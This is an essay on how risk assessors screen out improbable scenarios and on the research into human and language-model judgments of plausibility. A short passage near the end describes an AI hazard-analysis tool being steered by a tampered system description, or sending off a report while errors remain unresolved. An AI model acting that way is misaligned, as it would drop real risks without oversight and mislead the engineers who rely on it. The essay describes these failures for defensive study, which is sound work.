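Westinghouse sells such plants and has an interest in cheaper screening, but part of its engineers' case is sound. They suggest excluding disasters so large that damage to the plant would hardly add to them, such as the impact of an asteroid more than 1.5 kilometres wide. No change to the plant would avert much of that loss. However, this would not remove the problem in their own table, where the largest contribution comes from objects 25 to 50 metres across. Such an impact would devastate a region, but most of the country could still suffer from a reactor accident. The estimate for those objects is deliberately pessimistic, so more analysis might lower it. Whether that analysis is worth an engineer's time depends on its cost and the loss it could avert.

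### A place for everything else

All of these limits apply to scenarios someone has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick, whose work Touzet and colleagues summarise, defined risk in 1981 through three questions about each scenario: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They also added a formal catch-all entry for scenarios missing from the list, which makes the list complete by definition. The assessor has to give this entry a probability like any other, using whatever evidence there is, including the fact that no such accident has happened yet.

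That evidence is much weaker than the cutoffs suggest. Suppose reactors of some type have run for a combined 5,000 years without an accident from an unlisted cause. Counting zero accidents as half an event, as the Westinghouse engineers did for solar flares, gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year for the catch-all. Lowering that to 1 in 100 million from experience alone would take 50 million years of operation without such an accident. Engineers can argue for a lower figure from the plant's design, but then the estimate has to include the chance that their argument is wrong.

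The catch-all can also hold the probability of scenarios that a team drops. The team in the chemical plant example could study none of its 500 accidents and still record a 4.9% chance under "everything else". That entry is too general to guide a specific fix, such as redesigning a valve, but it might justify general protection such as a containment building or an evacuation plan. It would also stop the team from reporting a risk of zero. But people tend to give the catch-all too little probability.

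### May very small probabilities be ignored?

So far we have treated a cutoff as a way to save work. Some philosophers and risk analysts defend the stronger principle that a small enough risk, which they call *de minimis*, should not count in a decision at all.

Much of the appeal of this principle comes from Pascal's mugging, a case Nick Bostrom published in 2009, drawing on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a version in which a stranger asks for a small sum and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If the victim gives the promise a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being true, it is worth 1,000 happy days on average, so paying seems worthwhile. If the victim thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more. Nearly everyone thinks the victim should keep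 the money.

One defence of choosing by average outcome is that it works out in the long run. Kosonen points out that this defence fails when the prize is so unlikely that someone could accept such offers for a lifetime and almost certainly never win. Bradley Monton concludes that rational people must ignore very small probabilities, because each person lives only once and maximising the average gives too little weight to how that one life goes. Nicholas Smith holds that people are allowed to ignore them, since decisions are practical and cannot require infinite precision.

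The mugging involves probabilities far below the cutoffs in most risk assessments, so it gives little reason to ignore a chance of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point in reply to people who raise the mugging against warnings about AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Some remote dangers can also be ruled out without a cutoff, using Hansson's test of looking for an equally good opposing story. Ord and colleagues reason the same way about the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. The test works less well against the mugger, whose promise is at least slight evidence that paying is better than refusing.

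The principle has the same problem with splitting as the hospital committee had. In a game described by Pruss (2022), a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number, such as a billion. With that maximum, the average prize is about half a billion dollars, and the player can lose at most one dollar. But each particular prize has a chance of about 1 in a billion, so someone who ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in a million would ignore all of them and see no reason to play.

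*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) presents a dilemma about how many people to count when assessing a risk. If a chemical gives each person in a country of 10 million a 1 in a million chance of dying, the country can expect ten deaths. But if those people live in towns of 100, the chance of a death in any one town is 1 in 10,000, so with a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 every town ignores the chemical. A regulator who looks at the whole country would see the risk, but Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the regulator would also have to count future people and the other chemicals they will meet. No ordinary person or agency could do that, so the principle would no longer save any effort.

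Kosonen, who is sympathetic to ignoring tiny probabilities, accepts a similar result. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, giving everyone a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so the shot seems good for each of them, but it will probably injure somebody. Kosonen concludes that an action can be worse overall even though it is better for every individual once small probabilities are ignored. This gives Kosonen grounds to object to the shot, but it means giving up a principle that many economists and philosophers take for granted.

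Lundgren and Stefánsson's other objection doesn't require many people to be at risk. Suppose an analyst is comparing two playground paints that are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the analyst ignores that risk because it is tiny, the analyst must rate the paints as equal, although one is safer and costs no more. The objection applies only to the version of the principle that ignores small risks completely, but it does show that a low probability is a poor reason to refuse a free precaution.

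One possible fix, proposed in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is to group neighbouring outcomes before applying the cutoff, so that Pruss's player would consider "between 400 and 500 million dollars" as one possibility. This works well when outcomes lie on a scale, but it is harder to apply to a list of accidents, where someone has to decide which ones are neighbours. In the playground case, one could let tiny risks break ties, but *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* reports that in more complicated cases this still leads to choosing an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none.

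That essay also describes tail discounting, which deals with splitting more directly. The decision-maker ranks all outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. Dividing an outcome into pieces does not change where the slice ends. With a slice of 1 in 1,000, the method would remove about ten of the chemical plant's 500 accidents and keep the other 490. The ten removed would be the worst ones, so the method is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes.

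In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) proposes ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. No result of a fair lottery is more abnormal than another, so this test doesn't discard them all just because each is improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* that the playground objection still applies, since a cancer case could be abnormal enough to ignore. Smith has defended the theory and suggested changes to it. When used to screen hazards, the theory also shares the weakness of judging scenarios by fit, since the hospital committee would have found its clock failure abnormal.

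Aven and Seif offer a more practical defence, calling the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) dispute it in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

A perfect repair may not exist. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Imagine someone with one guaranteed year of good life who receives a series of offers, each multiplying the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.99. Each trade looks excellent, but after 3,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10 trillion. It is reckless to accept every trade and judge the last position better than the first. But anyone who stops somewhere has refused an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra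 risk, and could be made to refuse a gain of any size. The only other option is to say that each position is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuition against reckless choices, though strong, cannot be right in every case.

Assessors can screen scenarios before philosophers resolve this, because they can drop a scenario to save work without treating its probability as zero. Lundgren and Stefánsson are right that nobody can add up every risk to a whole population over all time, but the analysts at one nuclear plant can add up the risks they have dropped there. The analysts' 5% limit also holds for many plants combined. If 100 plants each drop at most 5% of their estimated risk, they drop at most 5% of the combined total. If each plant instead ignored a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident,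 and the accidents were independent, together they would be ignoring an almost 1 in 10 yearly chance of at least one accident.

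## How do people judge whether an unfamiliar failure is plausible?

A team can add up the risks it has dropped only if someone has listed them and given each a sensible probability. An unfamiliar failure usually has no accident records, so people have to use their judgment to estimate its probability or call it implausible. In experiments, they rely heavily on what comes easily to mind. They tend to underrate causes that nobody has mentioned and overrate those that make a convincing story.

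### Causes missing from a list

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the same researchers had published in 1978 about cars that will not start. They showed college students a fault tree, here a chart that grouped the possible causes into seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many delays each branch had caused.

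Other students saw a chart that left out three of the six branches, which were the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Their instructions warned them that the list was probably incomplete. Students with the full chart blamed those three branches for 39 failures out of 100 and put another 7.8 under "all other problems". If students with the shorter chart had allowed for the missing branches, they would have put about 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put 14. They assigned most of the missing failures to causes they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43.

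The experimenters also tried a chart without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and they tested professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "All other problems", full chart | Shortened chart | Consistent answer | Share of missing failures moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 | 16% |
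| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems harsh, since on the same shortened chart the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures and the students 16%. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, says the effect was much greater for non-mechanics, which fits the figures better. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports the same pattern, in which more knowledgeable people still make the error, but a smaller one. When Dubé-Rioux and Russo repeated the experiment with managers in 1988, the managers also made the error, though it was smaller after they had thought of more causes themselves.

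The "consistent answer" in the table comes from other people's estimates, not from repair records. People may give too much weight to any cause that has its own branch, in which case the full chart made mischief look more common than it is. So we can't tell from the experiment which chart produced more accurate estimates, but the estimates depended heavily on how someone drew up the list. That is a problem for anyone who uses a list to screen risks.

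In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened chart also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. This is worrying for plausibility filters because a team might drop scenarios only to save work, intending to remember that they exist. Someone who later estimates the total risk while looking at the shortened list will probably still estimate too low.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the original error. The best known is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come easily to mind. Someone who doesn't see the ignition on the chart may not think of it. The second is ambiguity. A failure such as a bad cable might fit several branches, so people whose chart lacks the right branch can put it under a neighbouring one. The third is that people may trust the chart, assuming that whoever drew it included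 the main causes. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and watched people think up causes and sort them into categories as separate tasks. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity can add to the error.

Availability also affects a team that writes its own list, because causes that didn't occur to its members when they wrote the list are unlikely to occur to them when they estimate "everything else". Such a team would have little to worry about if the students had only been trusting the experimenter's chart.

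### Similarity to known events

When somebody mentions an unfamiliar failure, people may judge whether it could happen by searching their memory for something similar. Slovic and colleagues quote Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s and found that they seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about.

In *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, Goulding and Friedman (2021) looked for this pattern using 80 events. Some were ordinary, such as eating an apple, and others were improbable, futuristic or impossible, such as eating lightning for dinner. One group of American adults rated from 1 to 5 whether each event could ever happen in real life. A separate group rated whether they had heard of each event, or a similar one, happening. The researchers recruited 303 people online and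 kept the 120 who passed attention and comprehension checks.

The average ratings for possibility and similarity rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of this was inevitable because the events included obvious cases such as eating apples, which everyone has heard of, and eating lightning, which nobody has. The correlation was 0.61 for the 18 ambiguous events left after the researchers removed those that people commonly rated as definitely impossible or definitely similar to something known. This second figure is more informative, but with so few events it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.84. Including the people who had failed the checks hardly changed the results.

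Goulding and Friedman stress that these are correlations between group averages, which can't show that any individual judged an event possible because a similar one came to mind. Knowledge of how things work could explain both ratings. Many people think a brain transplant could happen one day, perhaps because they have heard of heart transplants, or perhaps because they can roughly imagine the surgery.

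The evidence about cause is better for children. Goulding and Friedman describe an earlier experiment in which they told children aged four and a half to six about something improbable, such as a person who owned a pet elephant. The children then often accepted that someone could own a pet zebra, which children of that age usually deny. An improbable fact of a different kind didn't have the same effect, so the children weren't just becoming more willing to believe anything.

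*Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of such research. The research began with a 2007 study in which Shtulman and Carey asked children whether various events could happen in real life. Children of all ages gave the same answers as adults about ordinary events and about impossible ones, such as turning applesauce back into an apple. But most four- to six-year-olds said that nobody could drink onion juice or grow a beard down to their toes. Eight-year-olds accepted more of these events, though still far fewer than adults. Other researchers have since found the same tendency in China and Iran, and with unfamiliar machines such as voice changers and motion detectors.

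The children seem to call an event impossible only when it is strange as well as rare. When they see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understand that someone could pull out the red marble without looking. The invented hospital committee similarly distinguished a night without any power from a clock that locks a drug cabinet.

Adults readily accept that strange events can happen, at least when an experimenter asks them, even if they have to answer quickly. But time pressure makes them more likely to say that *immoral* events are impossible, which suggests that people's first judgments of what can happen depend partly on what people are supposed to do. A rushed security team might therefore be slow to consider sabotage by a trusted colleague, though this extrapolates far from a laboratory result.

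The review covers three theories of why children reject these events: they can't think of circumstances in which the event would happen, they know of no precedent, or they confuse what is normal with what is possible. Goulding and colleagues judge that none explains the evidence decisively. The first theory would suggest helping a risk assessor by explaining how a failure could happen, and the second by giving an example of a similar failure.

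### "Plausible", "probable" and "surprising"

If people's estimates stay close to what they know, rewording the question might move them further away. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this with 264 adults recruited online, who all had university degrees but no special expertise in the topics. Each participant studied diagrams of the forces that affect Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. The diagrams came with the figures for August 2021, which were 2,989 deaths and a median house price of £264,244. Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for the median price in August 2022. The instructions asked each group for either "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values.

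Every participant saw a simple diagram for one topic and a complex diagram for the other. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

| | "Surprising" | "Plausible" | "Probable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths, simple diagram | 39,935 | 4,032 | 5,123 |
| Covid-19 deaths, complex diagram | 10,120 | 10,739 | 5,172 |
| House price, simple diagram | £174,251 | £100,123 | £66,413 |
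| House price, complex diagram | £212,619 | £82,857 | £85,378 |

For house prices, the word "surprising" clearly widened the range. The "surprising" range was wider than the "plausible" range by 0.66 standard deviations and wider than the "probable" range by 0.85, which are medium to large effects by the usual conventions. For Covid-19 deaths, the differences were 0.29 and 0.33. The choice of word accounted for about 14% of the variation in the ranges for house prices and 3% in the ranges for deaths.

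The result for deaths is less certain than it looks from those averages. The whole effect came from people who saw the simple diagram. Among those who saw the complex one, "surprising" produced a slightly narrower range than "plausible". The standard deviation for the simple diagram was about 124,000 deaths, three times the average range, so a few people probably gave very large figures that pulled the average up. The complexity of the diagram had no statistically significant effect of its own.

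According to the paper's abstract, "plausible" and "probable" values did not differ significantly. But for house prices, the "plausible" range was wider by 0.27 standard deviations, with a reported p-value of 0.039, which is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The reported p-values appear to come from one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.08 for the house-price comparison and about 0.06 for the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" in the Covid-19 task, so neither would meet that threshold.

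On this evidence, asking for "plausible" extremes widens people's ranges slightly more than asking for "probable" ones, if at all. That is a problem for scenario planners, who chose the word because they hoped it would free people from thinking about probabilities. Asking for "surprising" extremes widens the ranges more, at least for house prices, so a team might ask for surprises. But a wider range isn't necessarily more accurate, since anyone can widen a range by naming wild figures. Experts who know why house prices have moved in the past may also respond to the wording differently from people recruited online.

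### Why details make a scenario seem likelier

A detailed story can make people overrate an unfamiliar danger. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, some participants estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although any flood caused by the earthquake would also count for the first question.

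Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, because the detail might be false. But a detail can supply a cause and make the events easier to picture. An earthquake, for example, gives people a reason for a flood that they might not have thought of. This is close to what Connell and Keane's model of plausibility would predict, because the model scores events higher when familiar causes link them.

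The error also occurs without a story. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, used sets of three spinners, each with part of its circle coloured black. Participants estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The true answers were 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%. This chance can't be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner, but fewer than half of the participants consistently respected that limit. As a group, participants greatly overestimated the answers, and even those who respected the limit tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

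Fischhoff also presented the spinners as a lottery with a $100 prize, replaced them with plain percentages, and used them to represent a leak from a hazardous waste site, a person's exposure to the chemicals and an illness that followed. Many people misunderstood the problem in every version. A survey sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency had just used pairs of spinners to explain the risks of hazardous waste to the public, and the people who helped develop it had said they liked the format.

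Fischhoff summarises an earlier experiment by Slovic in which people were more willing to bet on four fairly likely events all happening than on a single unlikely event with the same overall chance. For example, four coin tosses have a 1 in 16 chance of all landing heads, but each toss on its own looks promising. In a threat model, a failure with many reasonable-looking steps could likewise seem more likely than it is.

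Heuer describes a related shortcut among intelligence analysts. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a report is true, and a 75% chance that an attack will follow if it is. Multiplying the two gives 56%, but analysts often decide the report is good enough, treat it as certain, and still put the chance of an attack at 75%. Heuer's 56% is slightly too low if an attack could still happen when the report is false. If the chance of an attack in that case were 20%, the overall chance would be 61%.

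A team that distrusts its intuition can multiply the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, but the result will be far too low if the steps share a cause. A risk assessor may therefore find a scenario too convincing as a story and then dismiss it too quickly after doing the arithmetic.

News coverage affects which dangers people can picture. Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. On average, participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated deaths from diabetes and stomach cancer. In two newspapers the researchers checked, articles about homicide outnumbered those about deaths from disease by about three to one, even though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The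 correlation between participants' estimates and the number of deaths the papers reported was about 0.70. Slovic and colleagues point out that the influence could run both ways, because editors may print what readers already care about.

These biases can favour some unfamiliar dangers over others. A new kind of attack that resembles a film may get more attention than it deserves, while a slow failure in a maintenance system gets less. Slovic and colleagues add that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. They cite the scientists who raised the possible dangers of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and soon regretted it. They quote Rosenberg, who wrote that scarier scenarios received more publicity and that people forgot the dangers were hypothetical.

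### How sure people are when they are wrong

Screening would be less risky if people knew when their judgments were weak. Slovic and colleagues asked 66 people which of two causes of death was more common and had them state the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, although those odds imply 99%. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong about 10% of the time. A second group heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on matching confidence to accuracy. It gave fewer extreme odds but was still wrong 4% of the time when it gave odds of a million to one.

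Some of the questions were misleading, which probably made people look worse than they would on an ordinary set. For example, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides were more common than suicides, when suicides were more common. But a screener judging an unfamiliar failure may well face a misleading question too, because the cases that come to mind are the familiar ones.

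Experts can also be overconfident when they go beyond their data. In a 1976 study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range with an intended 50% chance of containing the right answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as intended and the engineers' errors independent, all seven would have missed less than 1% of the time. However, the engineers were judging the same embankment, so they may all have made the same mistake.

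These results are a good reason to distrust very small probabilities that rest on intuition alone. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the chance that the argument is wrong can easily be larger than the risk being estimated. The results don't mean that one in ten events with a stated probability of one in a million will happen, because choosing the more common of two causes of death is a different task from estimating how often a reactor will fail.

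People can also become too confident because they have seen no evidence of a danger. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after US intelligence agencies had reported no sign that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have considered that India might be hiding its preparations. If it was, they could expect to see very little even before a test, so the lack of signs was almost no evidence against one. A clean accident record can be just as uninformative, as Ariane 4's was.

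Heuer also describes experiments in which psychologists gave people false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The psychologists later explained that they had fixed the scores in advance, but many participants still believed they were unusually good or bad at the task. One possible reason, which Heuer calls speculative, is that they had already found explanations for their scores, such as having an empathetic personality, and these still seemed convincing. If this is right, a team that has explained to itself why a failure can't happen may keep that conclusion after the original reason no longer holds.

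### The absurdity heuristic

Some writers on catastrophic risk have hypothesized a more specific bias, in which people dismiss ideas because they seem strange. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described an "absurdity heuristic", in which people treat an event as improbable because it is so unlike what they consider typical. Anders Sandberg, who studies risks to humanity's future, has written of a "silliness heuristic", in which people dismiss an idea because it sounds silly. These habits can also be sensible. For example, people are usually right to doubt a report of an object falling upwards.

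The experiments support part of Yudkowsky's idea. Adults rate events as more possible the more they resemble known events, and giving children a similar example changes their answers. The marble experiments suggest that strangeness and low probability have separate effects, at least for children.

Other results count against a strong version of the absurdity heuristic, in which adults reject whatever strikes them as strange. Adults in these studies mostly accepted that odd events could happen, even when they had to answer quickly. If the heuristic affects them, it probably lowers their estimate of how likely an event is or stops them from thinking about it further. Goulding and Friedman acknowledge that their five-point scale may have measured likelihood rather than possibility, which would fit the first effect. The second would be harder to detect in this kind of experiment, because the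 researchers asked participants about every event, whereas a risk assessor can ignore a strange idea without rating it.

Sandberg's suggestion has less direct support. The same experiments apply if an idea sounds silly because it is unfamiliar. But an idea can also sound silly because colleagues would laugh at it, and the experiments didn't test this because participants answered questions alone on a website. Testing it would require groups whose members know each other and have reputations to protect, as in a real risk meeting.

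Even if the absurdity heuristic were well established, that wouldn't mean people reject too many strange scenarios. Whether they do depends on how many of the scenarios are real, how much harm those would do and how much effort it would take to check them, and an experiment about onion juice can't measure any of these.

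## How well do AI models judge unfamiliar events?

Organisations now use AI models for some of this judging. Engineers use them to draft lists of hazards, security teams use them to find flaws and sort reports, and AI developers use them to write test scenarios for other models. These models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up the human habit of judging an event by its similarity to known ones. But that text also describes far more kinds of failure than any committee has heard of.

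### Two ways to measure a model's judgment

A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next word of a text. Given the words "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", it assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole sentence gives the probability of the sentence:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

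Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ by one word, or they can ask the model which is more likely. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) uses both methods on 395 pairs of sentences. For a sentence that could end in "arrow" or "interview", it compares the probabilities of the two words and separately asks the model which is more likely to come next.

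Measuring the probability a model assigns to a sentence can give different results from asking the model whether the event is plausible. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) found that sentence probabilities tracked plausibility in every model it tested, though less closely than people's judgments did. The models' answers to direct questions were unreliable and depended on how the researchers worded the question.

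Sentence probabilities measure how likely someone is to write a sentence, so they are an imperfect measure of how likely the event is. People rarely write that a man breathed all afternoon, although every living man does. People who screen risks with a model also normally act on its answers rather than its sentence probabilities, so studies of those probabilities apply only indirectly to risk screening.

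### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Most of the early evidence was encouraging. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on 1,215 pairs of sentences. Many pairs contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models almost always gave the possible event the higher probability. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unusual, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny.

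However, the possible events in these comparisons were also typical, so a model could do well just by recognising familiar situations. A plausibility filter has to tell an unusual event from an impossible one. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. They changed the last word of sentences such as the one about the cure to vary whether the event was possible, whether it was typical, and whether the word was related to the rest of the sentence. For example, a guest could discover a cure but has little to do with medicine, while a medication fits the topic but could not discover anything.

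They reported English results for 40 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The largest had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table shows how often the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, from the worst model to the best.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95–100% |
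| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 86–98% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69–79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43% |

Random guessing would get 50%, so every model in the last row did worse than chance. Larger models were no better. Michaelov and colleagues also followed a family of models called Pythia through training. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, got 46% of the hardest pairs right before training and 29% after, while its score for pairs like "doctor" and "medication" rose from 43% to 92%.

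The test is narrow, with 154 English pairs whose impossible events all involve a lifeless thing doing what only a living one can do. The models also tended to favour common words, though typicality and relatedness still mattered after the researchers controlled for word frequency. If the result extends to longer descriptions, a filter that used sentence probabilities might misjudge the invented hospital in the first section. People seldom write about clocks and drug cabinets together, so the filter might rank the clock failure below an impossible story full of medical words.

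Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, got a much better result from similar models. They wrote 70 phrases with four kinds of ending. For example, someone could bake a cake inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). On average, five models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, gave each kind a lower probability than the one before. A program that only counted word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion words and word fragments could not separate the four kinds, so the neural models had learned more than which words occur together.

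Hu and colleagues did not compare unrelated but possible endings with related but impossible ones, the comparison in which Michaelov and colleagues found the failure. They did ask 149 people to sort the same phrases. The participants agreed with the researchers' label for 96% of the probable phrases but only 55% of the improbable ones and 63% of the impossible ones. They called 7% of the improbable events impossible. Sorting the phrases is difficult partly because the boundaries between these categories are unclear. For example, a person who owns an air fryer may not think it improbable to bake a cake in one.

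*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful study for reconciling these results. It examines the long lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a sentence. The researchers took pairs of sentences from two categories, such as probable and impossible, subtracted one sentence's list from the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. This average gave a direction in the space of these numbers. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

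Lepori and colleagues then tried the method on the sentences Michaelov and colleagues had used. In models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, sentence probabilities were again systematically wrong on the hardest pairs, but the internal directions reliably separated the sentences in those pairs. Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. One of their examples, from a 9-billion-parameter model, involves someone about to stay awake for a long time.

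| Time awake | People who said it was possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The internal directions clearly contain information that the sentence probability misses. However, almost half of the participants said that nobody could stay awake for more than five days, although people have done so. A model that matched their judgments perfectly would make the same mistake, so agreement with people is a poor substitute for accuracy when screening risks.

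These findings are compatible. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and words related to the topic are usually good predictions. In most sentences the possible event is also the typical one and uses related words, so sentence probabilities rank events sensibly, as Kauf and Hu and their colleagues found. Michaelov and colleagues chose sentences in which these properties conflict, and the models gave higher probabilities to those with related words. Lepori and colleagues found that the larger models also represented possibility separately, but extracting that information required labelled examples, and its presence doesn't guarantee that a model's answers use it. Adding one of the directions to a model's computations made its sentences stranger or impossible, which is some early evidence that the information can affect what a model writes.

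All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and none of the studies tested a model that reasons at length before it answers. A leading model today would almost certainly classify a guest discovering a cure as possible and a medication discovering one as impossible. Better models might still tend to favour descriptions that resemble familiar text. This tendency would be hardest to notice when the person asking doesn't know the answer either.

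### Events later than the training data

People can ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) includes a test of a model on eight such events, among them the 2024 Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse. The researchers chose events that the model reported having no reliable knowledge of, gave it 800 false claims about them, and asked for a verdict on each claim and the basis for it.

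The model labeled 55 to 63% of the claims about the Olympics, the bridge and two other events as ones it had no reliable basis for judging, compared with only 17% of the claims about the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum. Conspiracy stories about the Forum were common before the model's training data ended, so it could reject many claims using general knowledge, such as that the Forum does not implant microchips. It could also cite a match with a known conspiracy template, but it did so for only 9 of the 240 false claims that the researchers eventually used.

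Because these claims were all false, the experiment can't show how often a model rejects a strange event that really happened. The model's explanation of why it rejected them may also be wrong. But it would have the same grounds for rejecting a true report that looked like an old conspiracy story. A model with a search tool could correct itself by looking up a past event, but it can't look up an accident that hasn't happened yet.

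### Using models to find hazards

Engineers have several methods for finding hazards systematically, rather than relying on someone happening to think of them. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the parts of a system and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In a HAZOP study, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to what the system is meant to do. Engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions, including those between parts that are all working correctly.

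An analyst using STPA at the hospital might ask what happens if a cabinet stays locked when a nurse needs a drug, then look for causes. The analyst could ask this without having heard of a clock failure. Much of the work in all three methods is repetitive, and a model can easily go through thousands of combinations.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on using language models for safety engineering. Models quickly produced useful candidate hazards, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, made unstated assumptions and proposed weak precautions. Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that a model's scores for severity or likelihood can look reasonable without any support, and want experts to treat them as suggestions.

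If a model leaves rare hazards off its first draft of a hazard list, it in effect applies a plausibility filter before anyone sees the list. The fault-tree experiments suggest that an engineer who starts from that draft will probably underestimate how much is missing. The engineer could instead write a list first, then use the model's list to extend it.

The review doesn't report how many hazards the models missed, or whether experts working alone would have missed fewer. In 38 of the 90 papers, the researchers relied mainly on instructions to a model, without connecting it to a store of technical documents. This is a serious limitation when analyzing something like an infusion pump, where the danger may depend on how a particular alarm behaves when a nurse is in a hurry, and the relevant documents are usually private. Another 26 papers discussed ideas without fully building anything. Gangopadhyay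 and colleagues have some reason to stress these problems, since they are proposing their own system to fix them. But their complaint about testing is credible, because many studies used published examples whose answers a model may have seen in its training data.

The tool that runs the analysis can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool and finds several ways this can happen. Someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. The tool's governing rules could change between runs, or it could email a report while errors remained unresolved. Any of these could remove a real risk from the results without anyone judging it implausible.

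Some teams use one model to propose hazards and another to challenge them. This should catch some errors, but the two models may have been trained on much the same text. If both rate a failure as unlikely for the same reason, the second model adds little protection.

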